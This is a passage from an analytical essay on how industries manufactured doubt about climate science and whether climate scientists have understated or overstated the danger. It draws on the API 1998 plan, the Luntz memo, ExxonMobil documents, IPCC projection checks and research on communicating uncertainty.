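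The companies later also used the distinction between knowledge and proof to defend themselves against lawsuits. Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) reports a talk in which the historian Robert Proctor described this defence. After years of telling the public that the question was open, the companies told juries that everyone had always known smoking was harmful, although no one had proof, so a person who started in 1962 and later got lung cancer had only themselves to blame.

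Other industries took up the method. Scientific American's *Doubt Is Their Product* (2005) describes companies that hire researchers to cast doubt on studies of dangerous chemicals, and calls this "standard operating procedure in some parts of corporate America".

### The petroleum industry's plan of 1998

In December 1997 the Clinton administration agreed in Kyoto to a treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions, which still needed the US Senate's approval. The following April, Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, sent colleagues a draft plan for changing public opinion before the next round of talks that November. The plan, *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998), listed contributors from Exxon, Chevron and the electricity company Southern, along with advocacy groups including the Marshall Institute and the Science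 and Environmental Policy Project, which Singer had founded.

The planners thought their side had made a mistake by arguing mainly about cost. They believed an economic argument made the United States seem to put its own lifestyle above the concerns of humanity, while a scientific one would put it "in a stronger moral position". They defined victory as the point when average citizens and the media "understood" the uncertainties in climate science and those uncertainties had become part of the "conventional wisdom".

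The plan had three main parts. A media programme, costing $600,000 plus advertising, would recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the debate. A Global Climate Science Data Center, costing $5 million over at least two years, would serve as an alternative to the IPCC. Another $300,000 would pay for outreach to Congress, state officials, industry leaders and schools. The planners proposed to track progress with measures such as the share of news articles that raised questions about climate science and the number of teachers their material reached.

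The planners had tested the message in a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans". After hearing that some scientists thought there was not enough evidence of a long-term change caused by humans, 58 percent said they were more likely to oppose the treaty. The statement was true, but it left out how many scientists disagreed. Like the Climategate poll, the survey relied on people's own accounts of how their views had changed, but the result explains why the planners thought a modest claim would be enough.

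The planners may have been sincere. They wrote that "most true climate scientists" thought the science did not support the treaty, and climate science in 1998 did have large gaps. But an honest effort to explain those gaps would also have explained what scientists agreed on. The plan set no target for how well people understood the size of the uncertainties. It proposed building relationships with scientists "whose research in this field supports our position", so help depended on a scientist's conclusions.

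Walker's document was a draft meant to attract sponsors, so it shows what the group wanted to do, but not that anyone paid for all of it. AP's *Climate disinformation leaves lasting mark as world heats* reports that someone leaked the draft to *The New York Times* the same year.

### Luntz's advice to Republicans

Frank Luntz, an American pollster who advised the Republican Party, gave similar advice in a 2002 memo. He wrote that voters believed scientists had reached no consensus about global warming, and would change their views if they came to think the science was settled. He therefore advised Republicans to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue" and defer to scientists and other experts. CorpWatch's *USA*, a copy of a March 2003 *Guardian* report, quotes him describing the scientific debate as "closing [against us] but not yet closed". He evidently expected the evidence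 to keep strengthening and saw the remaining doubt as a temporary opportunity.

Luntz also preferred "climate change" to "global warming" because it sounded less frightening. Like Walker's group, he warned that economic arguments worked poorly with the people his side most needed to persuade.

In *Frank Luntz*, a 2006 Frontline interview, Luntz confirmed that he had written the paragraph about scientific certainty and defended it as accurate for 1997 and 1998, when he said the science was uncertain. He said that he would no longer include it in a memo and that he had never worked for the Bush administration. The dates weaken this defence. Luntz may well have written the paragraph earlier, but the same chapter of the memo mentions a decision about arsenic in drinking water that President Bush made in November 2001, so he was still circulating the advice after that. By then the IPCC had concluded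 that humans had caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years.

### What ExxonMobil wrote in private and in public

Exxon's record is a better test than a single memo because it includes its scientists' published climate research, their internal reports and the company's public statements. In 1988, the year of Schneider's editorial, an internal Exxon memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the enhanced greenhouse effect. In testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, the researcher Geoffrey Supran set this beside a 1991 coal and electricity industry strategy to "Reposition global warming as theory (not fact)".

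After journalists published some of Exxon's internal papers in 2015, the company accused them of quoting selectively and invited people to read all the documents. In response, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 documents in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, including 36 advertorials (paid advertisements written like editorials) from *The New York Times*. They classified each document by whether it acknowledged or doubted that global warming was real and human-caused. As a check, they each independently classified a random sample of 36 documents, and their overall verdicts agreed 89 percent of the time.

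They also tried not to count honest caveats as deception. They treated doubt that the world was warming as reasonable through 1990, and doubt that humans were the cause as reasonable through 1995, because the IPCC first reached those conclusions in those years.

| Type of document | Number that took a position | Share of these acknowledging human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 47 of 72 | 83% |
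| Internal documents | 20 of 32 | 80% |
| Other publications | 35 of 47 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 26 of 36 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81 percent expressed doubt. The figure for the internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, only 17 percent simply acknowledge human-caused warming, while 61 percent both acknowledge and doubt it and 22 percent only doubt it. The comparison still holds, but the difference is that Exxon's scientists presented the danger and the caveats together in private, much as Schneider thought scientists should, while the advertorials gave readers mostly the caveats. A 1979 study, for example, reported the prevailing theory that burning fossil fuels would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050", and added that the climate models were very uncertain.

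ExxonMobil objected that the study treated two companies as one. Before Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, Mobil ran the advertorials and Exxon did the internal research. Supran and Oreskes answered in a 2020 addendum with a wider search for advertisements. Among those from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72 percent expressed doubt. From 2000 to 2004, 12 of 16 advertorials by the merged company did so. The addendum also reports that Mobil paid for climate research at Columbia University in the 1990s, partly so that its scientists could learn from the experts there.

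The classification is sometimes too strict. It counts a 2007 advertorial as doubt, even though the advertorial called it "prudent to develop and implement strategies" against the risks "despite the areas of uncertainty that do exist", a statement consistent with Schneider's views. But that advertorial falls outside the main period, and most of the earlier examples express doubt much more plainly. A 1997 Mobil advertorial, for example, called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action that could plunge economies into turmoil".

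*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares 16 temperature projections by the company's scientists, found in 12 documents from 1977 to 2003, with what later happened. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were consistent with the observed warming. The lower figure comes from comparing all 16 projections with the rise in temperature over time, which 10 of them matched. The higher figure treats each graph or table as a single case, and 10 of 12 were consistent.

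Exxon's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for those of academic and government scientists. The study also calculated a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect forecast and anything below zero is worse than predicting no change. Exxon's projections averaged 67 percent and the independent ones 69 percent. One of Exxon's 1985 projections scored 99 percent, while the projections Hansen showed Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

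The margins of uncertainty were about 21 percent either way for Exxon's warming projections and 16 percent for the independent ones. Exxon's scientists were about as unsure as independent scientists, but their range did not include zero warming. In 2013, the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told shareholders that climate models were "not competent". Two years later he said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon's own 1982 projection implied a difference in warming of 1.3°C.

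A forecaster can be right and still have had good reason for doubt at the time, and projections with wide margins are easier to reconcile with later events. The paper discloses that two of its three researchers had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for selling oil shares. A spokesman quoted in *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* replied that the company's understanding had "developed along with that of the broader scientific community". The study's findings largely support him, which is a problem for the company because the broader scientific community was not telling the public that warming might be natural.

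### How far the campaigns moved anyone

Internal documents are good evidence of intent, because people write more frankly when they do not expect outsiders to read them. But they are poor evidence of effect, because a consultant has a reason to tell clients that a message works, and a plan to change public opinion does not show whether opinion changed.

It is hard to tell how much these documents affected American climate policy. Walker's group wanted to keep the United States from ratifying the Kyoto treaty, and the country never ratified it. But in July 1997, nine months before the draft plan, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the economy or exempt developing countries from limits. The senators' stated objections were the economic ones that the planners considered weak. President Bush did mention "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge", along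 with the cost, when he rejected the treaty in March 2001. But he wrote this before the surviving version of Luntz's memo, so Luntz may have been refining an argument his party already used.

The survey in Walker's plan supports the same conclusion, since half of the people questioned had doubts about climate science before the campaign started. Earlier advertising, ordinary news coverage, political loyalty or a cold winter may have caused some of these doubts. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare similar people who had and had not encountered the message. The industry papers offer no such comparison, but they do show that well-funded organizations thought public uncertainty was worth paying for.

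### From a caveat to a reason to wait

The argument in these campaigns usually has four steps, and the first is to quote a genuine caveat. In 2001 an ExxonMobil press release complained about a famous graph of past temperatures, on which the scientists who made it had drawn error bars: "The error bars are huge, yet some prefer to ignore them".

Next, the campaigner treats a gap in one part of the evidence as doubt about the whole finding. In a 2000 advertorial headed "Unsettled Science", ExxonMobil used Lloyd Keigwin's reconstruction of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic, to play down the human role in warming. Keigwin called this "very misleading", because one patch of ocean does not represent the planet. Similarly, a scientist can be unsure whether doubling carbon dioxide would bring 1.5 or 4.5 degrees of warming without doubting that it would warm the planet.

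The third step is to demand proof. In a 1997 advertorial, Mobil objected that scientists could not "predict with certainty" whether temperatures would rise, or by how much and where. No one can meet this standard for a future event, and Lawrence noted that conclusive proof of climatic harms comes too late to prevent them.

Finally, the campaigner presents delay as the neutral choice. The same advertorial ended with "Let's not rush to a decision at Kyoto". But emissions continue during the delay, which is what the emitters wanted.

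Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson (2008), in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*, explained why such arguments succeed even when most of the evidence points one way. They started, much as Rudner did, from the premise that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. An industry that persuades regulators to wait for certainty therefore only has to show that some doubt remains, which is almost always true. They concluded that companies could use this tactic to postpone most regulations, often for decades.

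Suppose a scientific assessment makes twenty claims, each with 95 percent confidence. If errors in different claims are independent, the chance that at least one claim is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, so a critic who looks for a mistake will probably find one. The main conclusion may still be secure, because it usually rests on several lines of evidence that would not all fail together.

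Officials can use a demand for certainty either to block an activity or to permit it. Freudenburg's *SCAMming environmental policy* illustrates this with two decisions by American agencies in December 2004. A task force "could not be sure" that prescription drugs imported from Canada would be safe, so it recommended keeping the imports illegal. The next day the Forest Service decided that it could not be sure logging would harm the environment, so it dropped a requirement to study the effects. In both cases officials were really deciding who had to provide the proof, and the language of uncertainty hid that decision. Environmental campaigners can do the same by demanding proof that a new product is completely safe.

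Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, doubted in 2004 that better evidence would end such disputes, whether or not anyone was manufacturing doubt. In the quarrel over Lomborg's sceptical book on the environment, he observed, both sides had scientists among their supporters and assumed that the facts would determine what people should do. He argued that nature is complicated enough that each side can find legitimate facts to support it, and that the disagreement is really about values. This describes many disputes over what to do, but it fits the advertorials less well, because they questioned whether humans were warming the planet at all, and evidence did answer that question.

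### Whether uncertainty is a reason to wait

An argument can be sound even if dishonest people use it, so the inference from "uncertain" to "wait" should be judged on its merits. In 2014, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues examined it for climate change and argued that greater uncertainty should usually increase concern. They reasoned that the damage from warming is convex, meaning that each extra degree does more harm than the one before.

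Suppose that damage equals the square of warming in degrees. If warming will certainly be 3 degrees, damage will be 3² = 9. If it is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4.5 degrees, the average is still 3, but the expected damage is

(1.5² + 4.5²) ÷ 2 = (2.25 + 20.25) ÷ 2 = 11.25.

Damage is 6.75 lower than in the certain case if the surprise is good and 11.25 higher if it is bad, so the uncertainty makes the outlook worse. When damage is the square of warming, the expected damage equals the square of the average warming plus its variance, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread. Here that is 9 + 2.25.

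The argument assumes that doubt widens the range without moving its centre. Someone with good evidence that high warming is unlikely can reasonably expect less damage, but pointing to a gap in the models does not provide that evidence. In this example, the expected damage falls below 9 if the chance of 4.5 degrees is below 37.5 percent and warming is otherwise 1.5 degrees.

The case for action depends on how much damage the action prevents, so higher expected damage does not always strengthen it. If a policy would lower the temperature by exactly one degree in every case, it would prevent 5 units of damage on average with or without the uncertainty. More realistically, a cut in emissions prevents more warming if the climate turns out to be more sensitive. If a policy reduces warming by a third, it prevents 5 units of damage when warming would certainly have been 3 degrees. If warming would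 have been either 1.5 or 4.5 degrees, with equal probability, it prevents 1.25 or 11.25 units, an average of 6.25. Uncertainty therefore makes this policy more valuable.

The best reply is that a government doesn't have to decide everything today. If it will soon learn which case is true, it may do better to keep its money for now. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value. Suppose the policy costs 4 units, which the government cannot recover. The table compares acting now with waiting for the answer and then acting only if the policy is worthwhile.

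| Choice | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|
| Act now | 6.25 − 4 = 2.25 |
| Wait and learn the answer; late action works as well as early action | ½ × (11.25 − 4) = 3.625 |
| Wait and learn the answer; late action prevents only 60% as much damage | ½ × (6.75 − 4) = 1.375 |
| Wait and learn nothing; late action prevents only 60% as much damage | 0, because the policy would now cost 4 to prevent 3.75 |

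Waiting is the better choice in the second row because it avoids spending 4 units on a mild problem. With these numbers, that holds only if late action prevents at least three-quarters as much damage as early action. A measure that costs less than 1.25 units is worth taking in both cases, so waiting for the answer gains nothing. If the government could recover its 4 units after learning that warming will be mild, it could act early and lose nothing.

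Waiting is therefore reasonable when an answer is coming soon, action is expensive and hard to undo, and the danger will not grow much in the meantime. Acting early is better when learning is slow and the damage is irreversible. Much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries, so cutting emissions later cannot fully make up for the delay. Closing a power station early is also hard to undo, which is a fair argument for starting with cheaper measures.

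In the 1980s it was unclear how fast scientists would resolve the uncertainties about warming, and some questions took much longer than others. Scientists settled quickly whether human-caused warming was detectable. Exxon's scientists had expected detection around 2000, and the IPCC reported a human influence in 1995. Scientists learned far more slowly how much warming to expect. In 1984 Henry Shaw, an Exxon scientist, told a company conference that leading research institutions expected 1.5 to 4.5 degrees of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC still gave that range as likely in 2013, and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4 degrees only in 2021. A government that decided in 1984 to wait for a better estimate would have waited 37 years. It would then have learned that the low end of the range, which had been the best reason for waiting, was the less likely part.

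## Whether climate scientists have understated or overstated the danger

Schneider's bind could lead scientists to overstate the danger if they care most about being effective, or to understate it if they fear being caught exaggerating. The IPCC has published projections since 1990, and many can now be checked against what the climate did. The first researchers to do this mostly found that the projections were about right or too mild, and that sea level was the main case where they were too mild.

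### Reticence about the ice sheets

Hansen, the NASA scientist who testified in 1988, came to believe that his colleagues were withholding or softening alarming conclusions, a tendency he called scientific reticence. Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, described being questioned in a lawsuit that carmakers had brought against California's air regulators. He had asserted that the sea would probably rise more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer told him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. He could not, although many had seemed deeply worried in conversations and emails.

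Hansen suspected that alarming papers harmed careers. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people saw the scientists who called this warning alarmist as more authoritative. After Hansen's 1981 paper on the effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group. He also recalled a conference in the late 1980s where participants told a journalist that in a secret ballot "most people would say the greenhouse warming is probably there", but were uneasy that he had said so to Congress.

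His main example was the incomplete sea-level projection in the IPCC's Fourth Assessment of 2007, which put the rise this century at 18–59 cm. News reports treated it as a reduction from the previous assessment. Richard Alley, one of the IPCC's lead authors, said they had resisted pressure to extrapolate the ice sheets' behaviour because "we don't know enough to give an answer".

This is testimony from one scientist with strong views, and Hansen conceded that he could not see how to prove that reticence existed. His own alternative has also done poorly so far. He supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade, reaching a total of about 5 metres by 2095 (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 cm). He said he could not prove the doubling time but thought it a better guess than a straight line. At that pace, the ice sheets should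 have been adding nearly 2 mm a year by the late 2010s. A satellite comparison by the IMBIE project put their loss in 2016–2020 at 372 billion tonnes a year, enough to raise sea level by about 1 mm a year. A few years of data cannot refute a forecast for a century, but they show that the IPCC had some reason to hesitate.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), looked for a pattern across many forecasts by reviewing earlier studies that compared IPCC projections with observations. The 2001 assessment, for example, projected an average sea-level rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than the models had simulated. None of the IPCC's projections included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than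 twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

A 2008 study by Pielke found that the first assessment, in 1990, had instead projected more warming and more sea-level rise than occurred. Temperature projections from the next three assessments, taken together, were in line with observations. Brysse and colleagues concluded that the projections in the later reports were either unbiased or too low, and suggested that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint and dispassion, so they demand more evidence for a frightening conclusion than for a dull one. Fear of political attack adds to this habit, but they thought the habit was older. For example, geologists had resisted the idea that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, even though no industry had a stake in the dispute.

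Some of their interviews support this directly. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than the published ones. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, said that each report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. He thought that industry's attacks on a lead author of the 1995 report had made later authors more careful.

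Some scientists had also learned caution from a false alarm. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, because its instruments had found high levels of a chlorine compound that destroys ozone. The end of the winter was unexpectedly warm, so the icy clouds needed for the ozone-destroying reactions did not form, and no hole appeared. Conservative newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases on the subject "until we have a complete story to tell". In 2011, after a long cold spell, a severe Arctic ozone hole did open. The 1992 warning would have held up better had NASA said that a hole would open if the stratosphere stayed cold.

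Brysse and colleagues identified four options for handling the ice sheets in 2007. The scientists could have used the existing models and warned of their faults, published several rough estimates, or called their range a probable lower bound. Instead they assumed that the ice would keep flowing at about its current rate. Several told interviewers that this was the best judgement possible at the time. However, calling the range a probable lower bound would have taken only a few extra words and prevented much of the misreading.

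Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller at NASA, was unconvinced, arguing in a 2019 RealClimate post that the examples showed a preference for things scientists can calculate, not a fear of drama. He pointed to researchers who had confidently predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice in the 2010s by extending a curve. Schmidt and other critics objected because the prediction had no physical basis. A fellow climate scientist replied in the comments that such researchers were exceptions, that colleagues ridicule those who make bold claims, and that writing by consensus favours whatever most authors can accept.

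Both may be right about the ice sheets. An estimate that includes only what the models can represent will be too low whenever the missing processes mostly make things worse. Scientists who followed this seemingly neutral rule would then understate the danger even if they had no aversion to drama.

### Which way new findings pointed

In *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge*, Freudenburg and Muselli (2010) asked whether new research tended to make the accepted picture of climate change better or worse, which they could check without waiting for outcomes. Their idea came partly from American forestry. Logging interests had hired experts to attack low estimates of how much timber the national forests could sustain, while nobody attacked the high estimates as hard. The accepted figures ended up more than twice as high as later work supported.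 If critics of climate science attack only the alarming findings, the consensus should come to understate the danger in the same way.

The study used 137 articles on new findings from four leading American newspapers, covering the hottest and coldest months of 1998–2002 and 2008. In 117 articles the news was worse than scientists had thought, in 15 it was about as expected, and in 5 it was better. The researchers chose these newspapers because earlier work had found that their coverage exaggerated how much scientists disagreed about warming, so the newspapers should, if anything, have favoured findings that challenged the consensus.

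That defence is weaker than it looks. A newspaper can quote too many skeptics in its political stories and still prefer bad news in its science pages. Selection at several stages could produce the ratio of worse to better, which was about 23 to 1, even though editors' taste alone seems unlikely to explain it. A finding has to get past a journal, a press office and an editor. If each were three times as likely to pass on bad news as good, an even split in the research would reach print at 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1. One person also did most of the sorting, and the senior researcher only spot-checked it. Freudenburg and Muselli urged caution in interpreting the result and called for other methods, so the count is best treated as a reason to look further.

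### Seepage and the warming "pause"

Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015) argued in *Seepage* that opponents had influenced how scientists framed their own questions. They defined seepage as scientists adopting language or assumptions that came from their political opponents and departed from normal scientific practice. They suggested three psychological reasons this could happen. People who know others stereotype them as alarmists may play down a threat. Scientists who constantly hear a minority view may think their own view is the rare one. And people tend to believe propaganda affects everyone but themselves.

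Their example was the slower surface warming of roughly 1998–2012, which contrarians called a "pause". According to Inside Climate News' *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science*, they examined more than 40 studies of it. All of them concluded that greenhouse warming was continuing, yet many opened by presenting the slowdown as a puzzle. According to one, it was "challenging the prevailing view that anthropogenic forcing causes climate warming". Scientists had long known that temperature does not rise in step with carbon dioxide. Replying to critics in *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, Lewandowsky pointed out that warming over the fifteen years to 2007 had been unusually fast, and that no comparable effort had gone into explaining it. The IPCC adopted the word "hiatus" over the German government's objections.

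Richard Betts of the UK Met Office objected that scientists had been studying short-term variability all along and that none really thought the slowdown threatened the theory. He later said that scientists "should be free to investigate whatever they wish", in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to research claiming 'pause' in global temperature increase never existed* (2018).

Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist at Reading, gave a more specific reason for studying the slowdown in Climate Lab Book's *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown*. He said scientists needed to explain why the observations had fallen below the models, whatever the absolute rate of warming. If the world had warmed by 0.3°C a decade while the models gave 0.5°C, they would have needed to do the same research. By his count, only about 10 of more than 250 simulations had warmed as slowly as the real world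 over one period. A statistician replied in the comments that this did not show that the underlying rate had changed, and Hawkins agreed that it probably had not. The research found that variations in the Pacific explained much of the gap, along with errors in the data and in the volcanic and solar influences fed into the models.

There is good evidence that seepage affected scientists' vocabulary, and Hawkins himself thought they had probably chosen the wrong words. The evidence that it affected their research is weaker, since that research answered a real question and improved the forecasts. Scientists have since reacted to a surprise in the other direction as well. Schmidt wrote in *Nature* that 2023, a record hot year, had been up to 0.2°C hotter than forecasters expected and that nobody could fully explain it.

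### Errors towards alarm

The IPCC's best-known mistake was in the same 2007 assessment as the cautious sea-level range. A chapter on Asia said the Himalayan glaciers had a very high likelihood of disappearing by 2035 if current rates continued. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine interview. The IPCC should have caught the error with simple arithmetic, because a glacier 200 metres thick that thins by a metre a year, faster than most Himalayan ice was thinning, lasts two centuries. When an Indian government paper questioned the claims about rapid retreat in 2009, the IPCC's chairman dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret and admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated.

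The error was in the volume on the impacts of climate change, while the comparisons Brysse and colleagues reviewed were mostly about the volume on physical science. An institution can be cautious where its experts debate the numbers closely and still be careless in a passage that few of them read. The chairman's response is better evidence than the error for the argument in Asterisk's essay *Merchants of Certainty* that climate science had become a "campaign against doubt".

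A larger and longer-lasting overstatement concerned future emissions. Modellers use a set of scenarios to represent what people might emit, and the highest was known as RCP8.5, later SSP5-8.5. In it, countries would make no effort to cut emissions and would expand their use of fossil fuels, and carbon dioxide would almost triple by 2100 (King, 2026, *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*). Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* explains that other scenarios without climate policy were equally plausible, some with far lower emissions, but that many people came to present RCP8.5 as "business as usual" because energy modellers and climate scientists communicated badly. It was written by one of the researchers who had criticized this misuse in *Nature* in 2020. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi had already questioned the scenario's enormous use of coal in 2017, including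 its use to make fuel for vehicles.

The average scenario without climate policy leads to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, according to Skeptical Science, while the IPCC's best estimate for SSP5-8.5 was 4.4°C. If damage grows with the square of warming, 4.4°C causes 1.58 times as much damage as 3.5°C (4.4² ÷ 3.5²). A study that called SSP5-8.5 business as usual would therefore have overstated the expected harm by more than half, even if its climate model was perfect.

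In April 2026 the group that designs the scenarios for the next IPCC report judged these emission levels "implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the group also found many of the lowest scenarios no longer matched what was happening, so the old set had included futures that were too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather told the newspaper that the complaint about business as usual was "a reasonable criticism". The new highest scenario reaches about 3.4°C of warming. Pielke, who had objected to RCP8.5 for years, stressed that the new scenario's designers do not regard it as business as usual either.

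According to *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead*, tens of thousands of papers used the discarded scenarios and now rest on "a foundation of sand". This criticism is fair to papers that presented their results as a forecast, but less fair to those that used strong warming to learn how crops or ice respond. An effect that appears at 3°C in such a simulation is still informative about a world that reaches 3°C by another route.

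The correction soon became a political argument. *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*, in Eos, reports that President Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE" on social media in May. In August his administration proposed removing most references to the scenario from the existing US National Climate Assessment. Dessler (2026) called this a serious mistake in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*. Dropping the highest emissions does not rule out very high warming. Pielke gives the new medium scenario a central estimate of 3.0°C. If the climate responds 40 percent more strongly than expected, the same emissions would lead to 4.2°C, close to the old scenario's best estimate.

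Some climate models also projected too much warming. Zelinka and colleagues reported in 2020 that in 10 of 27 new models, doubling carbon dioxide caused more than 4.5°C of warming, the top of the IPCC's old range. The main reason was how the models represented clouds. The IPCC reached its narrower 2021 range by weighing the models against measured warming and evidence from past climates, rather than averaging them. Hausfather and colleagues warned in *Nature* in 2022 that other researchers were still using plain averages, so studies of floods and harvests were assuming too much warming. Nobody had tuned the models to frighten people, and modellers found the fault themselves, but readers of those studies still received figures that were too high.

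### Projections against later observations

The most careful check of past temperature forecasts, by Hausfather and colleagues in 2020, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it. A projection can miss because the model's physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modelers assumed. When the team accounted for the actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

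The IPCC's headline figures can be checked in the same way. The observed rates here are rounded, and the temperature data run to about 2025.

| IPCC report | Projected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, business as usual | about 0.3°C of warming a decade | a little over 0.2°C |
| 1996, mid-range | just under 8 cm of sea-level rise in 30 years | about 9 cm |
| 2001 | less than 2 mm of sea-level rise a year | 3.3 mm (1993–2006) |
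| 2007 | about 0.2°C of warming a decade for two decades | about 0.25°C |

The 1990 figure was too high partly because emissions grew more slowly than the scenario assumed. The later temperature projection was close and, if anything, low. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024, the hottest year on record, at about 1.55°C above pre-industrial levels and 2025 at about 1.4°C. The record does not show that climate scientists habitually exaggerated or seriously understated the overall pace of warming.

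The sea-level comparison for 1996 comes from Törnqvist and colleagues (2025), who also examined the separate contributions to the total. The total was nearly right, but the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of the ice sheets by more than 2 cm and overestimated others. The nearly correct total hid the error in the ice-sheet estimate, where Hansen suspected one.

### Why scientists hold back or speak out

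Researchers have also asked scientists directly, because forecast errors do not reveal motives. In 2024 *The Guardian* contacted 843 senior IPCC authors and received 380 replies. Of those who replied, 77 percent expected at least 2.5°C of warming this century, and only 6 percent thought warming would stay within 1.5°C. These answers are gloomier than the target governments discuss, but they are largely predictions about politics, which IPCC reports do not forecast. The most worried authors may also have been the most likely to reply.

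Dablander and colleagues (2024) surveyed 9,220 scientists of all disciplines in 115 countries about what they did, or might do, about climate change. To become willing to act, scientists had to overcome both intellectual obstacles, such as doubting that an action would work, and practical ones. Those already willing faced mostly practical obstacles, so many silent scientists may just be busy. Fear does affect some scientists. Andrew Dessler, a professor at Texas A&M, told Lewandowsky that he had been attacked for public statements and "can't help but think that this causes me to water down what I say". Despite this pressure, he has since become one of the more outspoken scientists in the field.

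The wish to be effective can also lead to understatement. Some communication researchers hold that fear discourages people from working on a slow problem. A scientist who believes this may play down the worst cases to preserve hope. Schmidt, writing on RealClimate, called this a "reverse double ethical bind". He doubted that it was common, because scientists would have to believe that hiding the danger motivates people enough to justify the risk of losing their trust, and would have to promote a hope they did not share. He thought the evidence for it was slim and that scientists mostly say what they think is true. He advised scientists not to try to steer the public at all, because they cannot predict what a statement will lead people to do.

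### What a comparison with outcomes can miss

The verdict depends partly on which forecasts a reviewer chooses. The IPCC's 1996 sea level forecast looks nearly perfect, but its 2001 forecast looks more than a third too low. Several of the studies that Brysse and colleagues reviewed also used much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A fair test would list every forecast of a certain kind before anyone looked at the results.

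Whether scientists appear to have understated the danger also depends on when their projections are checked. In 2013, emissions had been following the IPCC's high-end scenarios and Arctic ice had just set another record low, which seemed to support the case for understatement. By 2026, modellers had abandoned the highest scenario, and the 2012 ice record had stood for more than a decade. Fast warming between 1990 and 2006 also helped the case for understatement, but Stefan Rahmstorf, who led the comparison of that warming with projections, had named natural variability as the first possible explanation, and warming then slowed.

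Even a complete list of outcomes would be weak evidence of whether forecasts had neglected extremes. Suppose a report correctly gives half a metre as the most likely sea level rise but omits a 5 percent chance of two metres. Nineteen times out of twenty, the sea will stay well below two metres and the report will look excellent. With 14 independent forecasts that each omitted such a risk, the chance of seeing at least one of the extremes would be only about half. Climate forecasts are also not independent, because they all concern one planet.

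The complaint that climate scientists have understated the danger is most convincing for outcomes outside the "likely" range, and people who disagree about much else share it. Curry (2019), in *Climate Change*, noted that the IPCC had concentrated on "likely" ranges, which it defines as covering at least two-thirds of the probability, and cited a warning that such numbers become anchored in policy makers' minds. Michael Mann, a climate scientist who seldom agrees with Curry, complained in an *Esquire* article excerpted by Quartz that colleagues who kept to the middle of the curve were not being properly scientific. Baylor Fox-Kemper, who helped lead the IPCC's 2021 chapter on sea level, said in *Q&A* (2023) that earlier reports had failed to convey "deep uncertainty", or possibilities whose likelihood nobody can calculate.

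In its 2021 report, the IPCC tried to correct this. It gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63–1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, but said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. An engineer planning a sea wall could use both figures. But the IPCC based the higher figure on SSP5-8.5, the scenario that modellers have since dropped, so the next assessment will have to establish how much of the danger remains at lower emissions.

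## Experiments on what stating uncertainty does to trust and belief

The double ethical bind rests on the assumption that caveats weaken a warning. Psychologists can test this by giving randomly chosen groups the same message with or without a statement of uncertainty and comparing their reactions. Dries, Claudia Schneider and colleagues pooled 28 such experiments in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (2026) and found no overall effect on trust in the source of the message. In 23 of the 28, any difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The result was the same for the seven experiments without major design flaws.

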